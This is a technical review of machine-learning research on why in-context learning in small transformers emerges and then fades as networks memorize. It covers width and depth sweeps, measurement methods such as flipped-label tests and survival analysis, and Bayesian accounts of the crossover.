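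The network can solve this task by counting how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence. An induction circuit does this, and it is the generalizing solution because it works on new chains. The network can also identify which of the *K* chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's table from its weights. Recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer observations than estimating a whole table, so memorization gives a lower training loss if the network can do it. Both solutions also have a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, not the order.

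The transformer had two layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 256 hidden units in each MLP. It always began with crude counting, then memorized the training chains if there were few of them. With more chains, it abruptly formed an induction circuit and generalized to new ones. At intermediate numbers of chains, it generalized in this way but later switched to memorization, so generalization was transient. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this intermediate range runs from about 94 chains to about 7,000, and they explain its two ends differently.

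To find the lower boundary, the researchers searched for the number of chains at which an induction circuit began to appear within 10,000 training steps. The change was sharp. When they trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains, most either formed the circuit early or never formed it.

The next experiments changed the learning speeds. One reduced the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state, which is part of the induction circuit, to a tenth of its normal size without changing the network's computation. The boundary roughly doubled. Another supplied the second MLP with the chain's true identity, which sped up memorization, and the boundary rose about tenfold. The gradient experiment is the cleaner test because it left the network's capacity unchanged. Supplying the chain's identity also removes the need to infer it from the sequence and carry it through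 the residual stream, so a rise would be expected there too if the network were short of capacity.

**The upper boundary.** Above this one, Gibson and colleagues propose, the network generalizes indefinitely because it can't memorize well enough to do better. This is hard to observe directly, since a network that is still generalizing when the run ends might have switched later. They instead measured the time between the appearance of the induction circuit and the point at which training loss fell below what the generalizing solution can achieve, which only memorization makes possible. This is nearly the same as the lifetime of the transient solution. It grew steeply with the number of chains, in proportion to

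(7,000 − *K*)<sup>−2</sup>

where 7,000 and the exponent come from the fit. According to this formula, generalization lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

Gibson and colleagues checked the estimate by counting how many chains each network had memorized. When there were more than roughly 250 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and a straight line through the memorized fractions reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations. Gibson and colleagues describe the boundary as a hypothesis and the cause they propose for it as likely.

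A rough estimate of storage, which is not from the paper, supports the paper's interpretation of both boundaries. The two-layer transformer has about 90,000 weights. Each transition table has 90 free numbers, since the probabilities for each current state must add up to 1. At the lower boundary, the network has almost 1,000 weights per table, which is plenty of storage. At the upper boundary, it has 13. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, that is about 46 bits per table, or half a bit for each free number.

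### Whether the upper boundary moves with network size

Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper boundary in the full transformer at only one size. To study how the boundary depends on size, they used a stripped-down model of the memorizing circuit. One MLP converts each pair of neighboring states into a vector, and the model averages these vectors over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain. A second MLP combines it with the current state to predict the next state. The model has no induction circuit, so the boundary is the number of chains at which its loss is no longer lower than that of the generalizing solution.

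The boundary rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector for dimensions below 100. In the transformer, the residual stream has to carry this vector, so its width limits the dimension. Adding a second hidden layer to the first MLP made almost no difference, but adding one to the second MLP raised the boundary from around 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. Looking up a chain's table is apparently harder than identifying which chain is present.

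This is good evidence that embedding width and MLP depth limit memorization in the stripped-down model, but its numbers don't apply to the transformer. Each MLP in the transformer has one hidden layer, and the stripped-down model's boundary for one hidden layer is far below 7,000. The boundary also comes from runs of 400,000 steps, so a network that memorizes slowly could be mistaken for one that lacks capacity. Adding hidden layers to an MLP also differs from adding transformer layers, which also adds attention.

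If the upper boundary rises with width, a wider transformer should lose generalization sooner, which is the opposite of what competition for the residual stream predicts. Suppose a wider network doubled the boundary to 14,000 chains and changed nothing else in the formula. With 4,000 training chains, the lifetime would shrink by a factor of (10,000/3,000)², or about 11. With 8,000 chains, generalization would go from permanent to transient.

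Width may also help generalization through a second mechanism. A task vector with about 100 dimensions can hold a sequence's whole table of transition frequencies, so the circuit that normally recognizes familiar chains can also generalize if the training set is diverse enough. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in a full transformer by forcing its second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction circuit. The network could still generalize once the stream was wider than 100 dimensions. A tester who finds generalization in a very wide network should therefore check which mechanism produces it before concluding that the induction circuit survived.

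### A wide network and a deep one on the same task

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained whole transformers of different sizes to study how networks memorize wrong answers. They used 40,000 four-digit additions and replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of the answers with random numbers. Every digit of a replacement differed from the correct digit, so the network had to learn addition and memorize the exceptions.

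Du and colleagues' main model had 4 layers and an embedding width of 256. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit on nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never been shown the correct answers to them. After step 5,000 it switched to the memorized wrong answers. Its accuracy on new sums stayed almost perfect, so the ability to add did not fade, and they found that memorization reused much of the mechanism for addition.

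The 4-layer network of width 256 memorized all the wrong answers, but an 8-layer network of width 128 did not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider models memorize better. Depth mattered more for generalization on a second task, which required the network to combine two facts about people. With 10% of the answers corrupted, a 4-layer network of width 256 reached only 68% accuracy on new questions, so the researchers used 8 layers instead.

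The addition result suggests that width matters, but the two networks also differ in depth and number of weights. Assuming the usual fourfold MLPs, the 4-layer network has about 3.1 million weights and the 8-layer one about 1.6 million. A lack of storage still seems an unlikely explanation. Even with 10% noise, there are 4,000 wrong answers of about 12.3 bits each, and recording which sums they belong to adds fewer than 20,000 bits. The total is below 70,000 bits, whereas 1.6 million weights at 0.78 bits each would hold about 1.2 million.

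That leaves the narrower stream and slower learning as possible causes, and the experiment can't distinguish them because every run on this task stopped after 12,000 steps. In the network that succeeded, memorization began only after step 5,000, so a slower network might have needed more than 12,000. Training the 8-layer network for much longer would help distinguish the two causes. If its accuracy on the wrong answers reached 100%, the network was only learning slowly, but if accuracy levelled off below that, the narrower stream would become the more likely cause.

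## Measuring how long the transient solution lasts

The start and end of the transient solution's lifetime have to be read from curves recorded during training. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a paper on how transformers classify from examples, describes the usual practice as tracking accuracy on sequences that only in-context learning (ICL) can solve. This accuracy shows whether the network can still do ICL, but not whether it still uses ICL when its stored associations favour a different answer. The two can differ for long stretches of training.

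### Test sequences that separate the strategies

The examples below follow the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which each sequence has two image-label pairs before the query. Suppose that throughout training character X has label 23, Q has 51, M has 8 and T has 140. Each test changes the context in a different way, and the last three columns show the answer each strategy produces.

| Sequence | Example | ICL | Context-constrained IWL | Pure IWL |
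|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Q 51, X ? | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Relabeled classes | X 0, Q 1, X ? | 0 | A guess | A guess |
| No match | M 8, T 140, X ? | A wrong label | A wrong label | 23 |
| Only the correct label | M 23, T 140, X ? | A guess | 23 | 23 |
| Flipped labels | X 51, Q 23, X ? | 51 | 23 | 23 |

The relabeled test is the standard measure of ICL. In the 2023 version, the context holds four drawings of each of two characters, and the experimenters randomly assign the labels 0 and 1 to the characters for each sequence. They count only those two labels as possible answers, so random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues also tried other pairs of labels, such as 15 and 20, and saw little difference.

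On the test with no match, the network must choose among all the labels it knows, so guessing scores close to zero. In 2025 the final two-layer network scored 0.08%, against 0.008% for guessing among 12,800 labels. Putting the correct label next to the wrong image also lets context-constrained in-weights learning (IWL) work.

The two strategies give different answers only on the flipped-label test. If the tester again counts only the two labels in the context, a score of 100% means that ICL determines every answer, 0% means that stored associations do, and 50% means that the two are evenly balanced. An untrained network also scores about 50% because it guesses, so a 50% score indicates balance only after ICL has emerged.

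### Where the tests disagree

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues replaced their trainable image network with one pretrained on photographs and kept fixed. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on the flipped test rose above 50% and then fell, while accuracy on the relabeled test did not decline before the runs ended. ICL did eventually fade in longer runs with 12,800 classes and the usual image network, so the flipped test had shown the decline earlier. With 1,600 classes, flipped accuracy rose slightly and then fell without reaching 50%, so ICL appeared in those networks but never dominated.

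A small calculation shows why the flipped test responds first. Suppose, as in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, that ICL adds a score *w* to the label it favours and stored associations add a score φ to theirs. On the relabeled test, φ goes to label 23, which doesn't count as an answer, so the ICL answer has probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>). On the flipped test, the two scores go to competing labels, so the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*w*−φ)</sup>). With *w* = 3 and φ = 4, the ICL answer has a probability of 95% on relabeled sequences and 27% on flipped ones.

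The 2025 experiments show how long this in-between state can last. ICL and context-constrained IWL were both present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, and accuracy on the flipped test fell during that time as the balance shifted. (The 2025 paper counts sequences and the 2023 paper counts steps of 32 sequences each, so this is roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps.)

Attention patterns can also mislead. After the switch, the layer-2 heads in the 2025 network still attended to the correct label on ordinary training sequences, because both strategies use those heads. Using this attention as the sign of ICL would lead to the conclusion that ICL never faded. Flipped sequences are a better place to measure attention, because on them the same heads first attended to the ICL answer and later to the stored one. This problem depends on the task. In the Markov-chain transformers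 of Gibson and colleagues, the memorizing circuit spreads its second-layer attention over the whole sequence, so focused attention in that layer does identify the induction circuit. They counted the circuit as formed when their attention measure, which runs up to about 1, passed 0.45.

### Turning a curve into a number

Singh and colleagues compared runs by peak height, peak onset and decay slope. A tester could also record how long ICL accuracy stays above some threshold. A larger network often reaches a higher peak, which affects both the slope and the time above the threshold, even if ICL decays at the same underlying rate.

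Suppose ICL accuracy peaks at 95% in one network and 70% in another, with chance at 50%. In both, accuracy above chance then decays exponentially, falling to 37% of its value every 5 million steps. Accuracy drops to 60% after 5 million × ln(45/10) = 7.5 million steps in the first network and 5 million × ln(20/10) = 3.5 million in the second, so by this measure ICL lasts about twice as long in the first. But just after the peak, the first network loses 9 percentage points per million steps and the second loses 4, so by decay slope ICL fades faster in the first.

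Accuracy also has a ceiling, which can make the slope misleading in the other direction. If *w* falls from 6 to 3 in one network, the probability of the ICL answer drops only from 99.8% to 95%. If *w* falls from 2 to 1 in another, the probability drops from 88% to 73%. Both networks lost half their ICL score, but the decline looks much gentler in the one that started higher.

Wurgaft and colleagues avoid accuracy altogether and compare the network's predictions with two ideal predictors. If *h* stands for the network, *G* for the generalizing predictor, *M* for the memorizing predictor, and *d* for a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, the relative distance is

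½ × [1 + (*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)) / *d*(*G*, *M*)]

The relative distance is 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. If the network's output is a mixture that gives weight *p* to the memorizing predictor, and *d* is straight-line distance, the relative distance is *p*. The time of transience is the step at which the relative distance reaches 0.5. This time counts from the start of training, so the transient solution's lifetime is the time of transience minus the time of emergence.

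Relative distance can hide a poor fit. A network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, as an untrained network might. Turnbull and Simon argue that the early solution typically doesn't reach the ideal generalizing predictor, so the relative distance may never get close to 0. It is therefore safer to also report both absolute distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues do. The method also needs a formula for each ideal predictor, which exists for drawing balls from urns or for linear regression, but not for handwritten characters.

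Gibson and colleagues treat the transient solution as over when training loss falls below the generalizing level, which probably happens before memorization dominates. In a mixture of the two ideal predictors, even a small weight on the memorizing one pushes the loss that low. The lifetimes they report are therefore not directly comparable with times at which the relative distance reaches 0.5.

### Two widths, ranked both ways

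The following curves are invented and show percent accuracy for two networks with embedding widths of 64 and 256. The wider network is better at ICL, but it also stores associations faster.

| Million steps since ICL emerged | Width 64, relabeled | Width 64, flipped | Width 256, relabeled | Width 256, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 96 |
| 2 | 87 | 86 | 97 | 92 |
| 4 | 83 | 79 | 96 | 65 |
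| 8 | 75 | 57 | 93 | 20 |
| 16 | 62 | 25 | 86 | 4 |
| 32 | 52 | 9 | 71 | 1 |

On the relabeled test, the wider network peaks higher than the narrow one and loses 11 points between 1 million and 16 million steps, while the narrow one loses 26. It stays above 75% for about 27 million steps instead of 8 million. From these curves alone, quadrupling the width appears to make ICL last more than three times as long.

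On the flipped test, the ranking reverses. Accuracy falls below 50% after about 9 million steps in the narrow network and about 5 million in the wide one, so stored associations take over sooner in the wide network. The two results are consistent because the wide network keeps the ability to do ICL for longer but stops relying on it earlier. A capacity argument based on the first result alone would miss that the wide network memorizes faster, which is the relevant effect under the kinetic account.

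### Runs that end too soon

When a run ends before the later solution dominates, the tester knows only that the transient solution's lifetime is longer than the time observed. Statisticians call this right-censoring. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, applies the idea to programs that the experimenter stops early. In the 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, ICL in the 12-layer network trained on ordinary data had not fully faded when the run ended, so its time to full fading is right-censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) also describes interval censoring, where the event falls somewhere between two observations, as every crossover between two saved checkpoints does.

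Leaving out the unfinished runs biases the comparison. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how long transformers of different widths take to memorize or generalize, but it discards any run that doesn't reach the required accuracy within the training budget and averages the rest. Suppose the transient solution lasts 4, 6, 9, 14 and 20 million steps in five seeds at one width, and half as long in each seed at another width. With a budget of 10 million steps after emergence, the finished runs average 6.3 million and 5.3 million steps, so a twofold difference appears to be only about 20%. The medians of all five runs, 9 million and 4.5 million, still give the right ratio because the middle run finishes at both widths.

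When runs stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimator uses the censored ones too. It estimates the share of runs whose transient solution survives past time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*)

The product covers every time up to *t* at which some run crossed over. *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of runs that crossed over at the *i*th such time, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number that were still under observation and had not crossed before it. Suppose that three of five runs cross over at 4, 6 and 9 million steps, one stops at 7 million without crossing, and one is still relying on ICL at 50 million. The estimate falls to 0.8, then to 0.6, and then, with only two runs left, to 0.3, so the median lifetime is 9 million steps. The mean isn't well defined when the longest observation is censored, as it is here (*Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations*,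 2020).

The estimator assumes that the decision to stop a run is unrelated to how much longer its transient solution would have lasted. In 2023, Singh and colleagues ended some runs early once in-context learning was clearly fading. If those runs had not yet crossed over, treating them as ordinary censored data would overstate the lifetime.

### Why lifetimes belong on a log scale

Under the kinetic account, faster memorization divides the lifetime by a fixed factor, which is the same shift on a log scale whether the lifetime was 1 million steps or 50 million. Averaging the logarithms also keeps one slow seed from dominating the result. The ordinary mean of 2 million and 50 million is 26 million, while the mean of their logarithms corresponds to 10 million.

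The simple estimate of competition for the residual stream, in which lifetime is proportional to embedding width, becomes a straight line with a slope of 1 when both axes are logarithmic. A tester can fit that slope, *b*, with

log(lifetime) = *a* + *b* × log(width) + noise

This is a form of the accelerated failure time model, a standard method for censored data. An unfinished run contributes the probability that its lifetime exceeds the time observed, so it doesn't have to be discarded.

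Checkpoints should follow the same scale. If each one comes 20% later than the last, 48 checkpoints cover training from step 10,000 to step 50 million and locate any crossover to within 20%. If the 48 checkpoints were evenly spaced, they would be more than a million steps apart and could miss the emergence of ICL.

### A primary measure

For tasks with labels that a tester can swap, the best primary measure is the time from the emergence of ICL to the crossover on the flipped test, on a log scale. A score of 50% on that test means that the two strategies are equally strong, whatever the network's size or peak accuracy, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold for the end of the lifetime. Thresholds near the top of a curve are especially troublesome because accuracy can plateau there. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of grokking (in which a network memorizes first and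 generalizes much later), uses a 98% threshold for validation accuracy because some runs stay just above 98% for many epochs, which a 99% threshold would have counted as delay. Flipped accuracy usually passes 50% quickly, so small errors in accuracy change the crossover time less.

A reasonable definition of emergence is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on the relabeled test reaches 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect, and stays at or above that level for the next few checkpoints. Repeating the analysis at 65% and 85% would show whether the ranking of network sizes depends on the threshold.

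The main weakness of this measure is that flipped accuracy can fall because stored associations have become stronger, even if ICL is intact, so it has to be paired with the relabeled test. If flipped accuracy is below 50% while relabeled accuracy stays near its peak, the network holds both solutions at once, as expected under the capacity-competition account when the residual stream is wide enough. If both fall, the network is losing ICL itself. Where formulas for the ideal predictors exist, relative distance provides an independent check on the crossover time.

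Some runs won't yield a lifetime. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, some seeds near the lower boundary had not formed an induction circuit after 50,000 steps, and in the 1,600-class networks ICL emerged but never dominated. Recording both as lifetimes of zero would mix up different outcomes, so the tester should report how often each happens at each size. ICL can also return after fading, as Singh and colleagues saw in a two-layer network with MLPs, trained on 12,800 classes with five drawings each. In such a run, the lifetime should end at the first lasting crossover, and the tester should report the return separately.

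## Wider embeddings and deeper stacks: the 2023 transformer experiments

The 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues varies network size in two sweeps, one over the number of layers and one over the embedding width. Both start from the default Omniglot network, which has 12 layers and 64 dimensions. They measure ICL by accuracy on the relabeled test, so they don't show when a network began to rely mainly on stored associations for its answers.

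### More layers, same residual stream

ICL faded at every depth Singh and colleagues tried. The height and timing of the peak showed no trend with depth, and the 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one. After the peak, accuracy fell at a similar rate across depths. They concluded that adding layers alone is unlikely to make ICL last.

Similar slopes don't guarantee similar lifetimes, because a network that starts from a lower peak falls below any given threshold sooner.

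The depth sweep is still informative, because extra layers add weights without widening the residual stream. The table gives rough sizes, assuming four MLP hidden units per embedding dimension and 8 heads per layer. The depths in the first two rows come from the paper, and the other two rows are examples for comparison.

| Layers | Embedding width | Weights in the stack | MLP hidden units | Attention heads |
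|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64 | 590,000 | 3,072 | 96 |
| 18 | 64 | 885,000 | 4,608 | 144 |
| 12 | 80 | 922,000 | 3,840 | 96 |
| 12 | 128 | 2,360,000 | 6,144 | 96 |

Going from 12 to 18 layers adds 50% more weights, hidden units and heads. If ICL and IWL competed for any of these, the deeper network should have kept ICL longer. It should have lost ICL sooner if limited capacity for memorization was what sustained ICL. The slopes show neither effect, as expected if the scarce resource were the residual stream, which has 64 dimensions in both networks. The lower peak at 18 layers might mean that extra layers crowd this stream, although a deeper network can also be harder to train at the same learning rate.

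However, this is a fairly weak test of whether the total number of weights matters. If lifetime grew in proportion to the weights, going from 12 to 18 layers would extend it by half, while doubling the embedding width would quadruple it. Anyone judging slopes by eye from two seeds could easily miss the smaller effect. A cleaner comparison would pair 18 layers at width 64 with 12 layers at width 80, which have nearly the same number of weights, but Singh and colleagues don't report such a pair.

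### Wider embeddings and the two controls

Networks with wider embeddings reached higher ICL peaks, lost ICL more gradually, and scored higher on the IWL test. Singh and colleagues had predicted the more gradual loss because a wider stream has more room for both solutions. But they noted that wider networks might simply be better at ICL, as they were at IWL, and so lose it later for reasons unrelated to competition.

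They ran two controls to check this, each at several widths:

- Some networks trained only on sequences like those in the relabeled test. Only ICL solves these.
- Other networks trained only on sequences whose context never contains the query's character. Only IWL solves these.

Width consistently helped the networks that could use only IWL, but did not consistently help those that could use only ICL. Because width didn't seem to improve ICL, Singh and colleagues concluded that the gentler fade on ordinary data was probably due to less competition between ICL and IWL.

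Singh and colleagues also cite the IWL-only runs as evidence that a network can learn the labels in its weights, so ICL's survival early in training is not merely due to an inability to memorize them. The runs do not show whether a network could store the labels and still keep ICL.

### Whether the controls point to competition

The argument from the controls has four premises:

- On ordinary data, ICL fades more gently in wider networks.
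- This happens either because width improves ICL or because it reduces interference from IWL.
- Width doesn't improve ICL in networks that can use only ICL.
- What width does for ICL in those networks, it also does in networks that learn both solutions.

If all four assumptions are true, the conclusion follows. The most doubtful seems to be that width affects ICL in the same way whether or not the late strategy is present, because Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that ICL forms slowly on its own but quickly when it reuses a second layer from the late strategy.

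Another experiment used second layers from a network that had trained only on context-constrained IWL and had never relied on ICL. Those layers helped only when they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. On ordinary data, then, ICL probably depends on parts of the late strategy that are only partly built.

Width may therefore also help by letting the network build the shared parts better, which would raise the ICL peak on ordinary data but do nothing for a network trained on ICL alone. This would produce the same 2023 results, but through more cooperation rather than less competition. This is a conjecture, since the 2025 experiments used a much smaller network with no MLPs, and their ICL-only task differs from the 2023 one, which has just two labels.

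The image network, which trains jointly with the transformer in the 2023 experiments, could produce a similar effect. IWL requires giving 20 different drawings of a character the same label, which pushes the image network to represent them alike. This makes it easier for ICL to match a query to a different drawing of the same character. If a wider embedding lets IWL shape these representations better, the resulting improvement in ICL would appear only when IWL is present.

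Better matching should also slow the fade, as the toy model from the 2025 paper illustrates. While ICL works well, its error is close to zero, so the late strategy's error enters the loss multiplied only by μ, that strategy's small advantage. Gradient descent therefore starts to build the late strategy at a speed proportional to μ. If μ comes from the difficulty of matching different drawings, a network that matches them better will have a smaller μ and keep ICL longer, even if the conflict between the two strategies, α, stays the same.

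The best evidence that in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for space in the residual stream is that increasing width improved IWL and slowed the loss of ICL. Under the kinetic account, in which two independent solutions simply race, a network that memorizes faster should lose ICL sooner, so the width sweep counts against that account. Competition can explain both effects, provided that space in the stream grows faster with width than the rate at which IWL fills it.

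The IWL-only runs would be stronger evidence if they had trained the strategy that actually replaces ICL. Their sequences do not reliably contain the right label in the context, so the network has to recall it from its weights alone. The late strategy in the 2025 network picks the right label out of the context, which is a different and probably easier task. A wider network could be better at recall without being any faster at picking labels out of the context. The 2025 paper trained networks on context-constrained IWL alone, but its main experiments all use a width of 64.

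"Better" could also mean higher final accuracy rather than faster learning, but only speed matters for the kinetic prediction. Other experiments in the 2023 paper suggest that speed does matter at a fixed network size. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of classes, ICL peaked higher and faded more gently. They also compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, and ICL lasted better with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160. They suggest this is because each class appears less often in training, which should slow memorization. The width sweep can't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of learning speed without a measurement of how fast each network learns the late strategy on ordinary data.

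Finally, accuracy may not show improvements in ICL. In his thesis, Singh trained two-layer networks on a task that only ICL could solve and found that they formed several partly redundant induction heads, whose outputs added together. ICL therefore doesn't use a fixed amount of capacity. If a wider network builds more redundancy, it can lose part of its ICL before accuracy drops. The ICL-only control would not reveal this if the networks already answered nearly every sequence correctly.

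Increasing the width enlarges the heads, the MLPs, the label embeddings and the output layer as well as the residual stream. With 1,600 labels and a separate output layer, the label embeddings and output layer together hold about 205,000 weights at width 64 and 410,000 at width 128, while adding layers doesn't change their size. In-weights learning (IWL) could use that extra storage directly. The width sweep makes competition for the residual stream more plausible, but the controls don't establish it.

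### Penalizing one part of the network at a time

Singh and colleagues found further support for competition when they applied an L2 penalty to only part of the network. ICL faded more slowly with the penalty on the MLPs or the image network, but not with the penalty on attention. The version in Singh's thesis gives two penalty strengths, 0.00001 and 0.0001, and shows about 16 million training steps, a third as many as the longest runs. The results therefore show a slower fade over that period, but not that ICL would have lasted to 50 million steps.

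Their interpretation relies on earlier work that locates stored facts in the MLPs. A penalty there weakens IWL, and ICL then survives better, so they infer that IWL normally displaces it. This seems right, but it is weak evidence about capacity because the kinetic account predicts the same outcome. If the penalty slows memorization, more training error remains, and that error keeps ICL strong without any change in capacity.

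The MLPs also can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 network had none and still lost ICL. Attention heads stored the associations in that network, so a penalty on attention might weaken IWL as well as ICL. This makes the attention-only run hard to interpret in either direction.

The image-network result suggests that IWL depends partly on components the sweeps were not meant to enlarge. In the paper, the image network has four groups of two blocks, with 16, 32, 32 and 64 channels. If each block contains two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions, the network has roughly 207,000 weights, about a third as many as the default transformer stack. Adding transformer layers does not change that number. If recognizing characters in the image network is the slow step in IWL, a deeper stack would not speed it up, which might be one reason depth had so little effect.

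### Two seeds and one schedule

Singh and colleagues ran every setting with two random seeds and saw no qualitative difference between them. Since ICL faded in nearly every setting, this is reasonable evidence that it fades, but much weaker evidence about how the rate of fading depends on size. If two seeds gave lifetimes of 10 and 12 million steps, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average, calculated on a log scale, would run from about 3.4 million to 35 million steps, because two observations give so little information about the spread. A twofold difference between two widths would fit within that interval.

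The experiments also used one learning-rate schedule, which may not suit every size equally well. The learning rate decays with the inverse square root of the step, so at step 4 million it is half what it was at step 1 million. A network whose ICL peaks later therefore changes less with each step, and its ICL will appear to fade more slowly even if nothing else differs. The slopes of ICL decay in this paper are comparable only between networks that peak at about the same time.

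From runs of at most 50 million steps, they conclude only that greater embedding width postpones the fade, at least in the range they tested. The width sweep therefore doesn't confirm that ICL stops fading above some width, which is the most distinctive prediction of the hypothesis that the fade comes from competition for the residual stream.

The paper's results on word vectors show a separate curve for each of the four LLaMA models, whose vectors have between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions. Those models supplied only the inputs. A linear layer converted each vector to the width of the small transformer, which did all the learning. The curves differ because of the word vectors and how they form classes, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger trained network keeps ICL longer.

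### What later experiments varied

Several later papers reproduced the fading of ICL, but mostly by changing the task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found it in transformers trained on Markov chains. As ICL declined, neurons appeared that encoded particular transitions from the training chains. The paper attributes the decline to a competing solution that fits the training data better but takes longer to learn and may be more complex to represent. This explanation requires the solutions to differ in learning speed and final performance, but it doesn't require the network to lack capacity.

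*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that ICL doesn't always fade. It lasted on a synthetic task in which every example in the context was relevant to the query. On an Omniglot task in which only half the examples were relevant, it declined but did not disappear. The proposed explanation is that ICL fades when it becomes less accurate than IWL on the task. This supports the concern about the width controls, since widening a network might change the accuracy of each method as well as the available capacity.

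*Softmax ≥ Linear* kept the network fixed, with one attention head followed by an MLP, and varied how much there was to memorize. Each sequence contained 30 labeled points in three dimensions. The labels came from one of *m* sets of five class vectors, which the network could either infer from the context or store. With *m* = 2, the network went almost straight to memorization. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. Storing the class vectors takes 240 numbers for 16 sets and about 31,000 for 2,048. The MLP might have been too small to store 31,000 numbers, or it might only have needed more time. Repeating the experiment with a larger MLP would help to distinguish these explanations.

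The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues comes closest to testing the architecture. Besides its main two-layer network, it covers versions with other random seeds, other position encodings, MLPs, and different numbers of classes and drawings. The number of classes and drawings changed how long in-context learning lasted and how strong it became, much as in the 2023 experiments, and with too few of either it didn't emerge. The variants don't include a sweep of embedding width.

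The slower fade in that paper's 12-layer network, mentioned earlier, doesn't necessarily contradict the depth sweep. Both it and the two-layer network have 64-dimensional streams in their standard form, but they differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what the ten extra layers contributed. The 12-layer network has longer sequences, MLPs, and three examples of the query's character instead of one. In the standard setups, its image network learns during training, while the two-layer network receives its images from a fixed, pretrained one. The learning rates also differ, since the two-layer network trains at a constant 0.00001.

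## Wider feed-forward layers and the infinite-width limit

Other researchers use a finite mixture of tasks drawn from a known distribution instead of handwritten characters, so that they can write down both competing solutions exactly. On these tasks, wider networks have tended to memorize more readily, which looks like the opposite of the 2023 result for embedding width.

### The two ideal predictors

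In in-context linear regression, each task is a linear rule. The experimenter draws a list of rules from a bell-shaped distribution before training, and each training sequence uses one of them. The sequence shows pairs of an input vector *x* and an output *y*, which is the rule applied to *x*, plus a little noise. The network has to predict the output for the next input.

The memorizing predictor uses the list. It gives each listed rule a weight of

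exp(−*E* / 2σ²)

where *E* is the rule's total squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then averages the rules in proportion to their weights, and after a few pairs one rule usually has nearly all the weight. The generalizing predictor uses only the distribution that the rules came from. Its best method is ridge regression, which is least squares with the estimated coefficients shrunk slightly toward zero.

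A one-dimensional case shows how the memorizing predictor differs from ridge regression. Suppose each input is a single number, so a rule is a slope, and the list holds two rules, with slopes +1 and −1. Let *s* be the least-squares slope of the pairs in the context, and let the squared inputs add up to 10 times the noise variance. The memorizing predictor's slope is then tanh(10*s*), and ridge regression's is 10*s*/11.

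| Slope estimated from the context | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| −0.3 | −1.00 | −0.27 |

On training sequences, *s* is close to +1 or −1, so the memorizing predictor is almost exactly right and ridge regression falls about 9% short. On a new rule with a slope of 0.5, the memorizing predictor gives twice the correct answer. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, so it is unclear why a network would generalize at all.

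### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues worked with three tasks for which they could write down both predictors:

- In the urn task, each sequence consists of random draws from one of the training urns, and the network predicts the next ball. The generalizing predictor counts each type of ball, adds one to every count and converts the counts to proportions. The memorizing predictor works out which training urns fit the counts.
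- In linear regression, the predictors are the two above.
- Classification follows Nguyen and Reddy's task, except that every appearance of an item adds fresh noise.

For each combination of settings, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They tracked the relative distance, which runs from 0 at the generalizing predictor to 1 at the memorizing one.

Their theory treats training as a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors. After *t* training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

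η = γ*t*<sup>1−α</sup>*g* − ln 2 × (*C*<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − *C*<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

and the network's output is a mixture that gives the memorizing predictor a weight of 1/(1 + e<sup>−η</sup>).

The first term is the evidence from the data, where *g* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, on average, on the training tasks. An ideal learner would add *g* to the log-odds with every sequence, but networks learn less from each successive step. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*<sup>α</sup>. Summing that curve over *t* steps gives an amount proportional to *t*<sup>1−α</sup>, and γ sets its scale.

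The second term is the penalty for complexity. *C*<sub>M</sub> and *C*<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the two predictors, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The estimate of a predictor's complexity is the size of the smallest file that four standard compression programs produce from its Python code and any tables it needs. The memorizing predictor needs the whole list of tasks, so *C*<sub>M</sub> grows with task diversity and *C*<sub>G</sub> does not.

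Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

*t*\* = [ln 2 × (*C*<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − *C*<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>) / (γ*g*)]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

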